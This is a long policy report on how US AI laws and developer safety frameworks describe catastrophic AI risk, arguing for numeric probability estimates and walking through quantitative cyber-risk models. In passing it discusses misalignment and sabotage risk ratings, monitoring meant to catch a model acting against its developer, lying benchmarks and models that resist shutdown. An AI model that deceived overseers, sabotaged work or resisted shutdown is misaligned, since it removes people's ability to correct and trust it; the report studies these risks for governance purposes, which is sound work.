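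California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of its catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from models they use internally. A summary that called this risk "very low" and explained why could satisfy the requirement without giving a number.

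SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This ban would be easier to enforce against a number than against a word. A company whose safety team's best estimate was 2% a year could publish "low" and say that it considers 2% low, but if it published 0.2%, it would have to explain the difference. For the same reason, a cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to use words unless the law required a number.

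New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share several duties with California's law, including safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Illinois bill was still awaiting the governor's signature when that piece was written, but Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which covers events in October 2026, counts Illinois among the states that have enacted safeguards.

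The US texts contain one reference to likelihood. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, and some chances are presumably too small to be material, but neither text gives a figure. US securities law offers one possible reading. Since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Basic v. Levinson*, courts have judged whether an uncertain event is material to investors by weighing its probability against its magnitude. If courts read the AI laws that way, a 0.2% yearly chance of a million deaths could be material even if the same chance of a minor accident would not be. They might instead treat such a small probability as immaterial, which would let a developer leave the scenario out of its assessment.

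### The FRONTIER Act's duties

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte released in June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills for different House committees.

The bill applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places heavier duties on larger developers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and commission an annual audit of whether it had followed that framework. A very large developer, with more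 than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to have a licensed outside body assess whether its safeguards were adequate.

Under the US House of Representatives bill, the framework must identify "risk thresholds", which are the criteria a developer uses to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability. In this report's terms, these are capability thresholds. The developer chooses them and could comply without deciding how likely a catastrophe would have to be before it stopped a release.

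Large developers would also send a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would do this at least every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule. The Under Secretary would keep the summaries confidential, but state attorneys general could also request them. As in California, the summaries would not need to include numbers. The bill bans knowingly inaccurate statements in the public report on each model but not in these summaries, although general federal law against lying to government agencies would still apply.

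The definition of catastrophic risk partly settles which baseline to use. It covers weapons assistance that "is not publicly available", and it excludes information available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained general-purpose model). A developer therefore couldn't exclude dangerous information simply because a competitor's chatbot already provides it, which would ease Koessler and colleagues' worry about baselines that include competitors' models. But the exclusion applies only to information, and it leaves open how to treat practical help, such as correcting an attacker's mistakes step by step.

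### Weighing benefits against risks

The FRONTIER Act also includes a test for whether safeguards are adequate. They are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. The outside bodies that assess very large developers would apply this test.

Read literally, the test compares expected benefit with expected harm. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits a year, and an assessor values each life at $10 million (both figures are invented). If the model creates a 0.01% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million people, its expected harm is 100 deaths a year, or $1 billion, so the model passes. Its expected harm would not reach $20 billion until the probability rose to 0.2% a year, which is 200,000 times Russell's limit for catastrophes of 1 in 100 million a year.

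The limit in the FRONTIER Act rises with the expected benefits, unlike a fixed limit such as Russell's, which is the same for every model. If the benefits in the example doubled to $40 billion, the permissible risk would double to 0.4% a year. Supporters of the bill could say that societies treat other useful but dangerous technologies this way. But the benefits go largely to the developer and its customers, while anyone could be a victim of a pandemic, and the test doesn't require that the people who bear the risk share in the benefits. An assessor also can't apply the test reliably without estimating the probability, and the bill doesn't require anyone to write that estimate down. Two assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one privately assumed 0.01% and the other 1%.

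A regulation could later fill this gap. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, could prescribe the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for reports, and could try to use these rules to require numeric estimates. Developers might object in court that a power over formats doesn't extend to a new duty to estimate probabilities, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as narrow. The outside assessors could also introduce numbers, since each would propose its own metrics and methods when applying for a licence, but one might use probabilities and another test scores.

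The bill's emergency power does not use probabilities either. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending one. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Because the definition covers timing but not likelihood, the Secretary, and then the courts, would have to decide whether a 1% chance of an attack next month was enough to justify an order.

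According to the summary from Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. A state law that made developers publish numeric risk estimates would probably fall under that prohibition. If the bill passed in this form without a federal rule on numeric estimates, it could make a numeric requirement less likely.

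### Other federal proposals

Senators Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy to collect data on how likely advanced AI systems are to cause serious incidents, including loss of control. Developers would have to give the programme the information it needed, and could not deploy a system until they had complied. Because the government would study the risk, the results would depend less on developers' own judgement. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

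Anthropic's draft bill grew out of a policy framework (Anthropic, 2026), which proposes that developers publish a report at least every six months on the risk that remains after safeguards in each of four categories: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The framework would not require a number, but the report should allow readers to reach a similar conclusion about the overall level of risk as they would with all of the company's information. An outside evaluator would also say whether it disagreed with the company's assessment. Without numbers, it would be hard to tell whether readers had reached a similar conclusion or whether the evaluator disagreed, because two people could both call a risk low when one means 1 in 1,000 and the other means 1 in 100,000.

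According to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating the draft bill. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds specify the size of the harm but not its probability. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only a federal judge could order the suspension, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override state rules on public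 disclosure of risk, according to Business Today, so it too could prevent states from requiring numeric risk estimates.

The senators' proposal was less definite. The main negotiators were the Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that they were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable.

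A well-known test in negligence law uses probabilities. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion incident by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents an expected $10 million of damage a year, so under this test a developer would have to adopt it. A court applying the test would need someone to provide a rough probability. But courts often judge reasonableness by industry custom, and a developer might then only need to show that its precautions matched those of its competitors.

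Several other proposals base their rules on capabilities. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligent AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a separate bill that would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. A regulator could enforce either bill without an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

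### Prospects in Congress

The Senate talks lost momentum within weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether they could introduce one before the November elections.

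Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every member voted.

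Some Republican support seems possible, since Cruz said after the elections that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). But by 4 December lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether to override state laws. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading ideas as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. It does not list numeric risk estimates, although a safety standard could include them.

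The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes when Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so a state could probably still require numeric estimates.

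## What do developers report about catastrophic risk today?

Since no law yet requires developers to give a probability of catastrophe, they decide how to describe the risk. The largest companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies on when a model needs stronger safeguards, as well as reports on particular models. These documents contain many figures, including test scores, rates of progress and amounts of damage. But the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in the versions described below, set no maximum probability of catastrophe, and Anthropic rates the danger in its risk reports with words such as "low".

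### What triggers stronger safeguards

Most of the triggers are capabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how companies word their thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

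Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is closer to a risk threshold. It applies when a model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm includes probability, and Anterola and colleagues note that the company measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. However, the threshold includes no figure, and "severe scale" could, for example, describe either the attack or the added expected harm. Suppose a model adds a 1% yearly chance of an attack that causes $10 billion in damage. The attack would be severe, but the added expected harm is $100 million a year, which may not be. Google DeepMind could defend saying that the model had or had not reached the threshold, and an outsider would have no basis for saying that it had.

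Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026, although its proposal for federal law would make developers report on cyberattacks. For each threshold, the policy recommends what the whole industry should be able to show. For example, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This claim about probability depends on what "significantly" means. In the toy case from the first section, the model tripled each group's chance of success,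 but the increase was only 2 in 10,000. Anthropic adds that it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve companies, is the best guide to Meta's and xAI's frameworks. Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud, and describes scenarios that could lead to them. It commits to stopping development if safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario, so the commitment might not cover a model that gave attackers the same help as a competitor's product. xAI defines the harm from misuse as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but does not state how likely that harm would have to be before the company acted.

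| Company | Version | Type of trigger | Key phrase | Probability given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Capability, or the pace of AI progress | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | No |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Capability | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | No |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Added expected harm (for cyberattacks) | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No |
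| Meta | As assessed in 2025 | Outcome that the model would make possible | "uniquely enable" | No |
| xAI | August 2025 | Size of harm (for misuse) | "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" | No |

Developers also differ in how much harm they count as severe. OpenAI's definition is death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That dollar amount is more than a hundred times xAI's, so the same reported probability would mean a far higher risk at OpenAI.

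### Numbers that are not risk estimates

The most precise numeric thresholds concern automated AI research. Anthropic's applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, which amounts to progress by a factor of 9. At double speed, a year would bring two years' worth of progress, or a factor of 81. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement applies if progress is five times as fast as in 2024 for several months, so that an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time. Progress could cross Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's. Both figures measure how fast AI is improving, and neither threshold includes an estimate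 of how likely a catastrophe becomes at that speed.

Numeric targets for safeguards are rarer. Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 10 out of 100 on them. Their example of a suitable target is a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. xAI came nearest in its August 2025 framework. For loss of control, it required that a model lie in less than half of cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, before being deployed.

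A pass mark of this kind isn't a risk estimate, because it leaves out how often the tested situation arises and what follows from a failure. If a model meets the 1% jailbreak target and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 10 times has about a 10% chance of getting through, and one who tries 500 times has about a 99% chance. As with a capability test, the risk also depends on how many attackers there are and what they could do with the answers. Similarly, a model that lies in 49% of MASK test cases passes, but the result doesn't show whether its lies in real use would be trivial or would conceal sabotage.

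Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a count of exchanges that took place without a safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. This count is useful for a risk model because it gives the number of opportunities for misuse. If one exchange in a million had sought help with a weapon, there would have been about 133 such exchanges. But a regulator would still need to know the true proportion, how useful the answers were, and whether anyone could have acted on them. An estimate can also be wrong about which safeguards are in place. If a company in this position had filed a figure for its models "with their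 current safeguards" in late 2025, it would have based the figure partly on a safeguard that was not running everywhere.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion had a checklist. A company received 0% on a criterion its framework did not mention, 10% for a minimal reference, 25% or 50% for partial coverage, and 75% or more for substantial detail. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

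The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The study calculated that a company adopting the best practice that any of the twelve had for each criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four groups of criteria. Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying each other, but they have less to copy in risk analysis.

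Companies scored especially poorly on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. No company scored more than 10% on the criterion for expressing tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Meta received that 10% for hoping to encourage research on quantifying risks, and OpenAI for defining severe harm. No framework described a process for deciding how much risk was acceptable, and none published probabilities for its risk scenarios.

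Some smaller developers rate the likelihood of harms. Cohere labels likelihood and severity from "Low" to "Very High", while NVIDIA multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability. Multiplying scores is useful for ranking problems, but it doesn't measure expected harm. If likelihood and severity each ran from 1 to 5, a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) would get the same score as a frequent nuisance (5 × 1).

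The overall scores depend heavily on SaferAI's view of good practice. The criteria come from a framework that SaferAI researchers proposed, and the study describes them as an aspiration. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The study scored what companies wrote, so a company with careful private estimates and a vague public policy would score badly. Other assessments rank Google DeepMind above Meta. None of this affects the finding that no framework stated an acceptable probability of harm, which anyone can check against the texts. The study covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but version 3.4 doesn't state an acceptable probability of harm either.

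### From "very low" to "low"

The rewritten policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, the company must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and an oversight trust must approve the report. Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the main ratings are given in words rather than numbers.

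The clearest series of ratings concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April it rated the risk "very low, but higher than" that of earlier models. The July system card for Claude Opus 5 still rated the risk "very low", but the company's August report and its September system card for Opus 5.5 rated it "low".

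In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept the label "very low" and added a qualification. If "very low" covered everything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the risk could rise a hundredfold without changing the label. Readers can infer from the change to "low" in August that Anthropic had become more worried, but not by how much, because even a small rise could have crossed the boundary between the labels. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The company also acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

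Other institutions' definitions don't help much in interpreting Anthropic's ratings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10%, while US intelligence analysts use it for 5% to 20%. Reactor designers would consider a 10% or 20% chance of a severe accident enormous. Those scales also rate only likelihood, whereas Anthropic's overall rating is of risk, which includes severity. Its misalignment rating concerns an AI system raising the chance of some later disaster, so anyone putting a number on it would need to define the event carefully.

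The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) goes further than a single label. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that it breaks expected harm into a sum over three kinds of misalignment. One is misalignment that Anthropic has already observed. The other two are undiscovered misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely and undiscovered misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, roughly speaking, the report multiplies three factors:

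expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × chance that nobody prevents the harm

This has the structure of a numeric estimate, but the report uses words instead of numbers. According to the post, the report rates the chance that undiscovered, widespread misalignment exists as "very low" and the chance that nobody prevents the harm as "somewhat low", but doesn't rate the amount of harm. These words are consistent with very different numbers. If "very low" means 5% and "somewhat low" means 40%, the chance that the misalignment exists and nobody prevents the harm is 2%. If they mean 0.1% and 20%, it is 0.02%, a hundred times less.

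Using words instead of numbers also makes it hard to check how Anthropic combined its evidence. The report supports its claim that severe, widespread misalignment is "very unlikely" with four arguments that are used to show only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several arguments can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them if they are largely independent. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% probability of misalignment and finds two pieces of evidence, each five times as likely if the model is safe as if it is misaligned. The probability falls to about 1% if the two are independent, but only to about 5% if the second repeats the first. The LessWrong post points out that many of Anthropic's claims share the assumption that its monitoring would catch a model acting against it. If Anthropic gave numbers, a reviewer could ask how far it had allowed for that overlap. METR,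 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report did not adequately support a "very low" risk rating for automated research.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In September, the company had released Opus 5.5 with its misalignment risk rated "low". The pause may have had causes other than misalignment risk, but outsiders could not have predicted it from that rating. They also could not use a capability threshold to judge when releases should resume, because the models will not become less capable while Anthropic improves its safeguards. If the company published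 a risk limit and its current risk estimate, outsiders could at least see how much further it thought it had to reduce the risk.

### What company leaders say in public

Some company leaders have been much more willing to give numbers in interviews. Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with an estimate of about 10% or 20% that AI would end humanity. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has declined to give a number but called the risk non-zero. Like the public estimates quoted in the first section, these remarks are about AI in general.

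Amodei's 25% is consistent with his company's rating of "low", even though Anthropic's policy also uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. If the 25% applied to the next ten years and the risk were spread evenly over time and across five developers, each developer would account for about 0.6% a year. But Amodei may think that most of the danger comes from later models, less careful companies or governments that misuse AI, in which case Anthropic's current models could account for far less. He could give the same answer in an interview whether he thought those models carried a yearly risk of 0.001% or 0.5%.

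## How would a developer arrive at a number?

A developer would need a risk model to replace a word such as "low" with a number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps for building one. Analysts choose scenarios, break each into quantities they can estimate, and estimate those quantities for a world without AI. They then pick test results that show what an AI model can do, estimate how an AI model with those results would change each quantity, and combine everything into an overall figure. Researchers at SaferAI have applied the method to cyberattacks, and others have tried to extend it to biological weapons.

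### Scenarios and steps

A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Five options for each would give 125 combinations, so analysts have to choose which to model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios. They favoured attacks common in the past, dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This is a sensible way to find where AI helps attackers most. But the average effect across the nine would probably overstate AI's effect on cybercrime in general, and a preference for common attacks could leave out new kinds that AI makes possible.

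Suppose a developer's first scenario is an attack by a small group that would kill about 200 people. Analysts need the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a success would cause. They can estimate the chance of success by breaking the attack into steps. If there are three steps, and attackers without AI have a 10% chance of completing each one after completing the previous one, their chance of completing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

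Attackers can sometimes complete a step in more than one way. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, an attacker who can try both has a 19% chance of completing the step. Analysts who overlooked one route would estimate 10%, making their estimate for the whole attack about half what it should be. If the attacker has time for only one route, 10% is correct.

Finer steps make each question easier to answer, but they also create more quantities whose errors may be related. Jackson and colleagues point out that 5 quantities form 10 pairs and 10 quantities form 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, usually without justification.

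### Filling in the quantities

To estimate the risk without AI, analysts start from incident records. These are incomplete because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, so analysts may have a fair idea of how many attacks succeed but not of how many people try. In the example, 20 attempts a year with a 0.1% chance of success produce 0.02 successful attacks a year, and so would 2 attempts with a 1% chance. But if AI persuaded ten more groups to try and changed nothing else, the yearly rate would rise to 0.03 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

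Tests of an AI model provide evidence about what attackers could do with its help, and experts have to translate the results into probabilities. Murray and colleagues used five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they asked experts how likely attackers would be to complete a given step of an attack if that task was the hardest their AI model could complete. When a developer releases a new model, it can look up the estimate that matches the model's test result without consulting the experts again. This would matter for a legal duty to report, because collecting one set of answers takes weeks or months.

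The method follows an established procedure for expert elicitation. Each expert first works alone and gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then meet with a facilitator to discuss their reasons, and afterwards revise their answers separately. The discussion can reveal that two people understood a question differently, and revising separately gives the most forceful speaker less influence over the final numbers.

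Suppose the experts in the example conclude that, with AI, attempts would rise from 20 to 30 a year and the chances of completing the three steps would become 15%, 20% and 10%. Each attempt would then have a 0.3% chance of success.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Expected deaths a year, at 200 per attack | 4 | 18 |

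The AI model adds 0.07 successful attacks a year, or 14 expected deaths. More attempts alone would add 0.01 successful attacks a year, and a higher chance of success alone would add 0.04. The remaining 0.02 arises because the ten additional groups also benefit from the higher chance of success. A developer that assessed each effect separately and added the results would miss this 0.02.

To report a probability, the developer has to convert these rates. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate, 0.09 a year means about an 8.6% chance of at least one attack in a year, compared with about 2% without AI. (These figures are much higher than the 0.2% in the invented filing because the inputs were chosen for easy arithmetic.)

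The developer then repeats the exercise for its other scenarios and adds up the results. If a second scenario added 0.01 attacks a year with 1,000 deaths each, the total would be 0.08 additional attacks and 24 additional deaths a year. The sum is correct only if no attack appears in both scenarios. For instance, a model of criminals who steal and sell login details might include damage from the buyers' ransomware attacks, and a separate ransomware model might include the same damage. The total also omits scenarios that nobody modelled, so the developer would have to make a separate allowance for them or say that the figure leaves them out.

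### How uncertainty compounds

Suppose the developer knows the number of attempts, the chance of success and the number of deaths per attack each to within a factor of 3. That is, there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. If the errors are independent and lognormal, they partly cancel out, and the developer knows the product to within a factor of

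e^(√3 × ln 3) ≈ 6.7

The estimate of 18 deaths a year with AI therefore has a 90% range of about 3 to 121, which includes the central estimate of 4 deaths without AI. Whether the developer can be confident that its model adds any risk depends on how far the two estimates share errors. If both use the same figure for deaths per attack, an error in that figure changes the size of the difference between them but not which is higher.

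If all three errors were in the same direction, the factor would be 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and the range would run from less than 1 death a year to nearly 500. This could happen if every estimate relied on the same optimistic assumption about attackers' skills. Multiplying more quantities together also widens the range. Ten quantities, each known to within an independent factor of 3, give a product known only to within a factor of about 32. Breaking an attack into smaller steps therefore improves the final estimate only if analysts can estimate the small steps much more accurately than the large ones.

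Real estimates rarely fit such a simple formula, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each quantity from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the range around the final estimate. Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random for each run and draw every value from that expert's ranges. Mixing experts within a run would average those who are pessimistic about everything with optimists and hide how far apart their overall conclusions are.

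The mean in this example is well above the median, as it is in the invented filing. If the median is 18 deaths a year, the mean is about 35. When Murray and colleagues simulated their human experts' answers about ransomware, the mean was above the 75th percentile of the results.

### The SaferAI cyber models

The nine scenarios in the SaferAI study range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. Each scenario's model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack to get an expected yearly loss in dollars. Murray and colleagues based the chance of success on the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. They left out tactics that were not essential to a scenario and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every remaining tactic succeeds. An outside cybersecurity expert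 reviewed each baseline.

Murray and colleagues measured AI capability with two sets of tests. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Of the 43 experts they approached, nine agreed to take part. These nine worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

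With the best AI available in October 2025, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses from phishing by amateurs rose most, because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about targets. Losses rose considerably further with a hypothetical AI that could complete every test task. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly raised their chance of success or the damage they did.

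Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and state espionage. This was partly because the simulated experts predicted that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But it was also because the AI often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean even if the median stays the same. In the invented filing, whose range is a factor of 10 either way, the mean is about 2.7 times the median. With a factor of 3, it would be only about 1.25 times the median, so the expected loss would be less than half as large.

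For the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts estimated a larger increase in total risk, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. If the same pattern holds for the eight scenarios without human estimates, their results could be far too low. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and present them as a starting point for criticism.

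A developer couldn't just copy these models into a filing. They estimate average yearly losses, and Murray and colleagues concede that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders don't respond with new measures. To account for safeguards, Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past them. In the invented example, a 50% chance would reduce the additional deaths from 14 to 7 a year. The test results also dated quickly. The study assumed that the best AI could solve 55% of Cybench tasks, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because scores had reached about 93%.

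### From a test result to $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues used a similar model to put a dollar figure on a particular level of AI capability. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts (N) by the chance of success (P) and the harm per success (h), subtract the same product for a world without AI, and add up the differences:

added harm = Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

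Their baseline is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It combines global cybersecurity spending with a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, both scaled up to the whole world. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, because losses reported to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound, came to only $16.6 billion.

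They divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack, choosing the inputs so that the parts would add up. For example, they assumed 50,000 ransomware attacks a year on large companies, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which comes to $100 billion. They then estimated the effect of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 trials. They assumed that wide access to such a model would add 10% more ransomware attempts, and they took the 60% success rate from the simulation. This adds 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion of harm a year. The added harm across all ten types comes to $67.9 billion.

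This calculation includes only the additional attempts and leaves out any improvement in the success of attackers who would have tried anyway, although the general formula allows for it. In the invented example, the same shortcut would give 10 × 0.3% × 200, or 6 additional deaths a year instead of 14. If AI raised existing attackers' success to the assumed rates for the low- and medium-skill attacks, the $67.9 billion would rise to about $164 billion. Anterola and colleagues also leave out AI's benefits to defenders, which would lower the figure. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from phishing and other low-skill attacks, the $67.9 billion would fall to about $31 billion.

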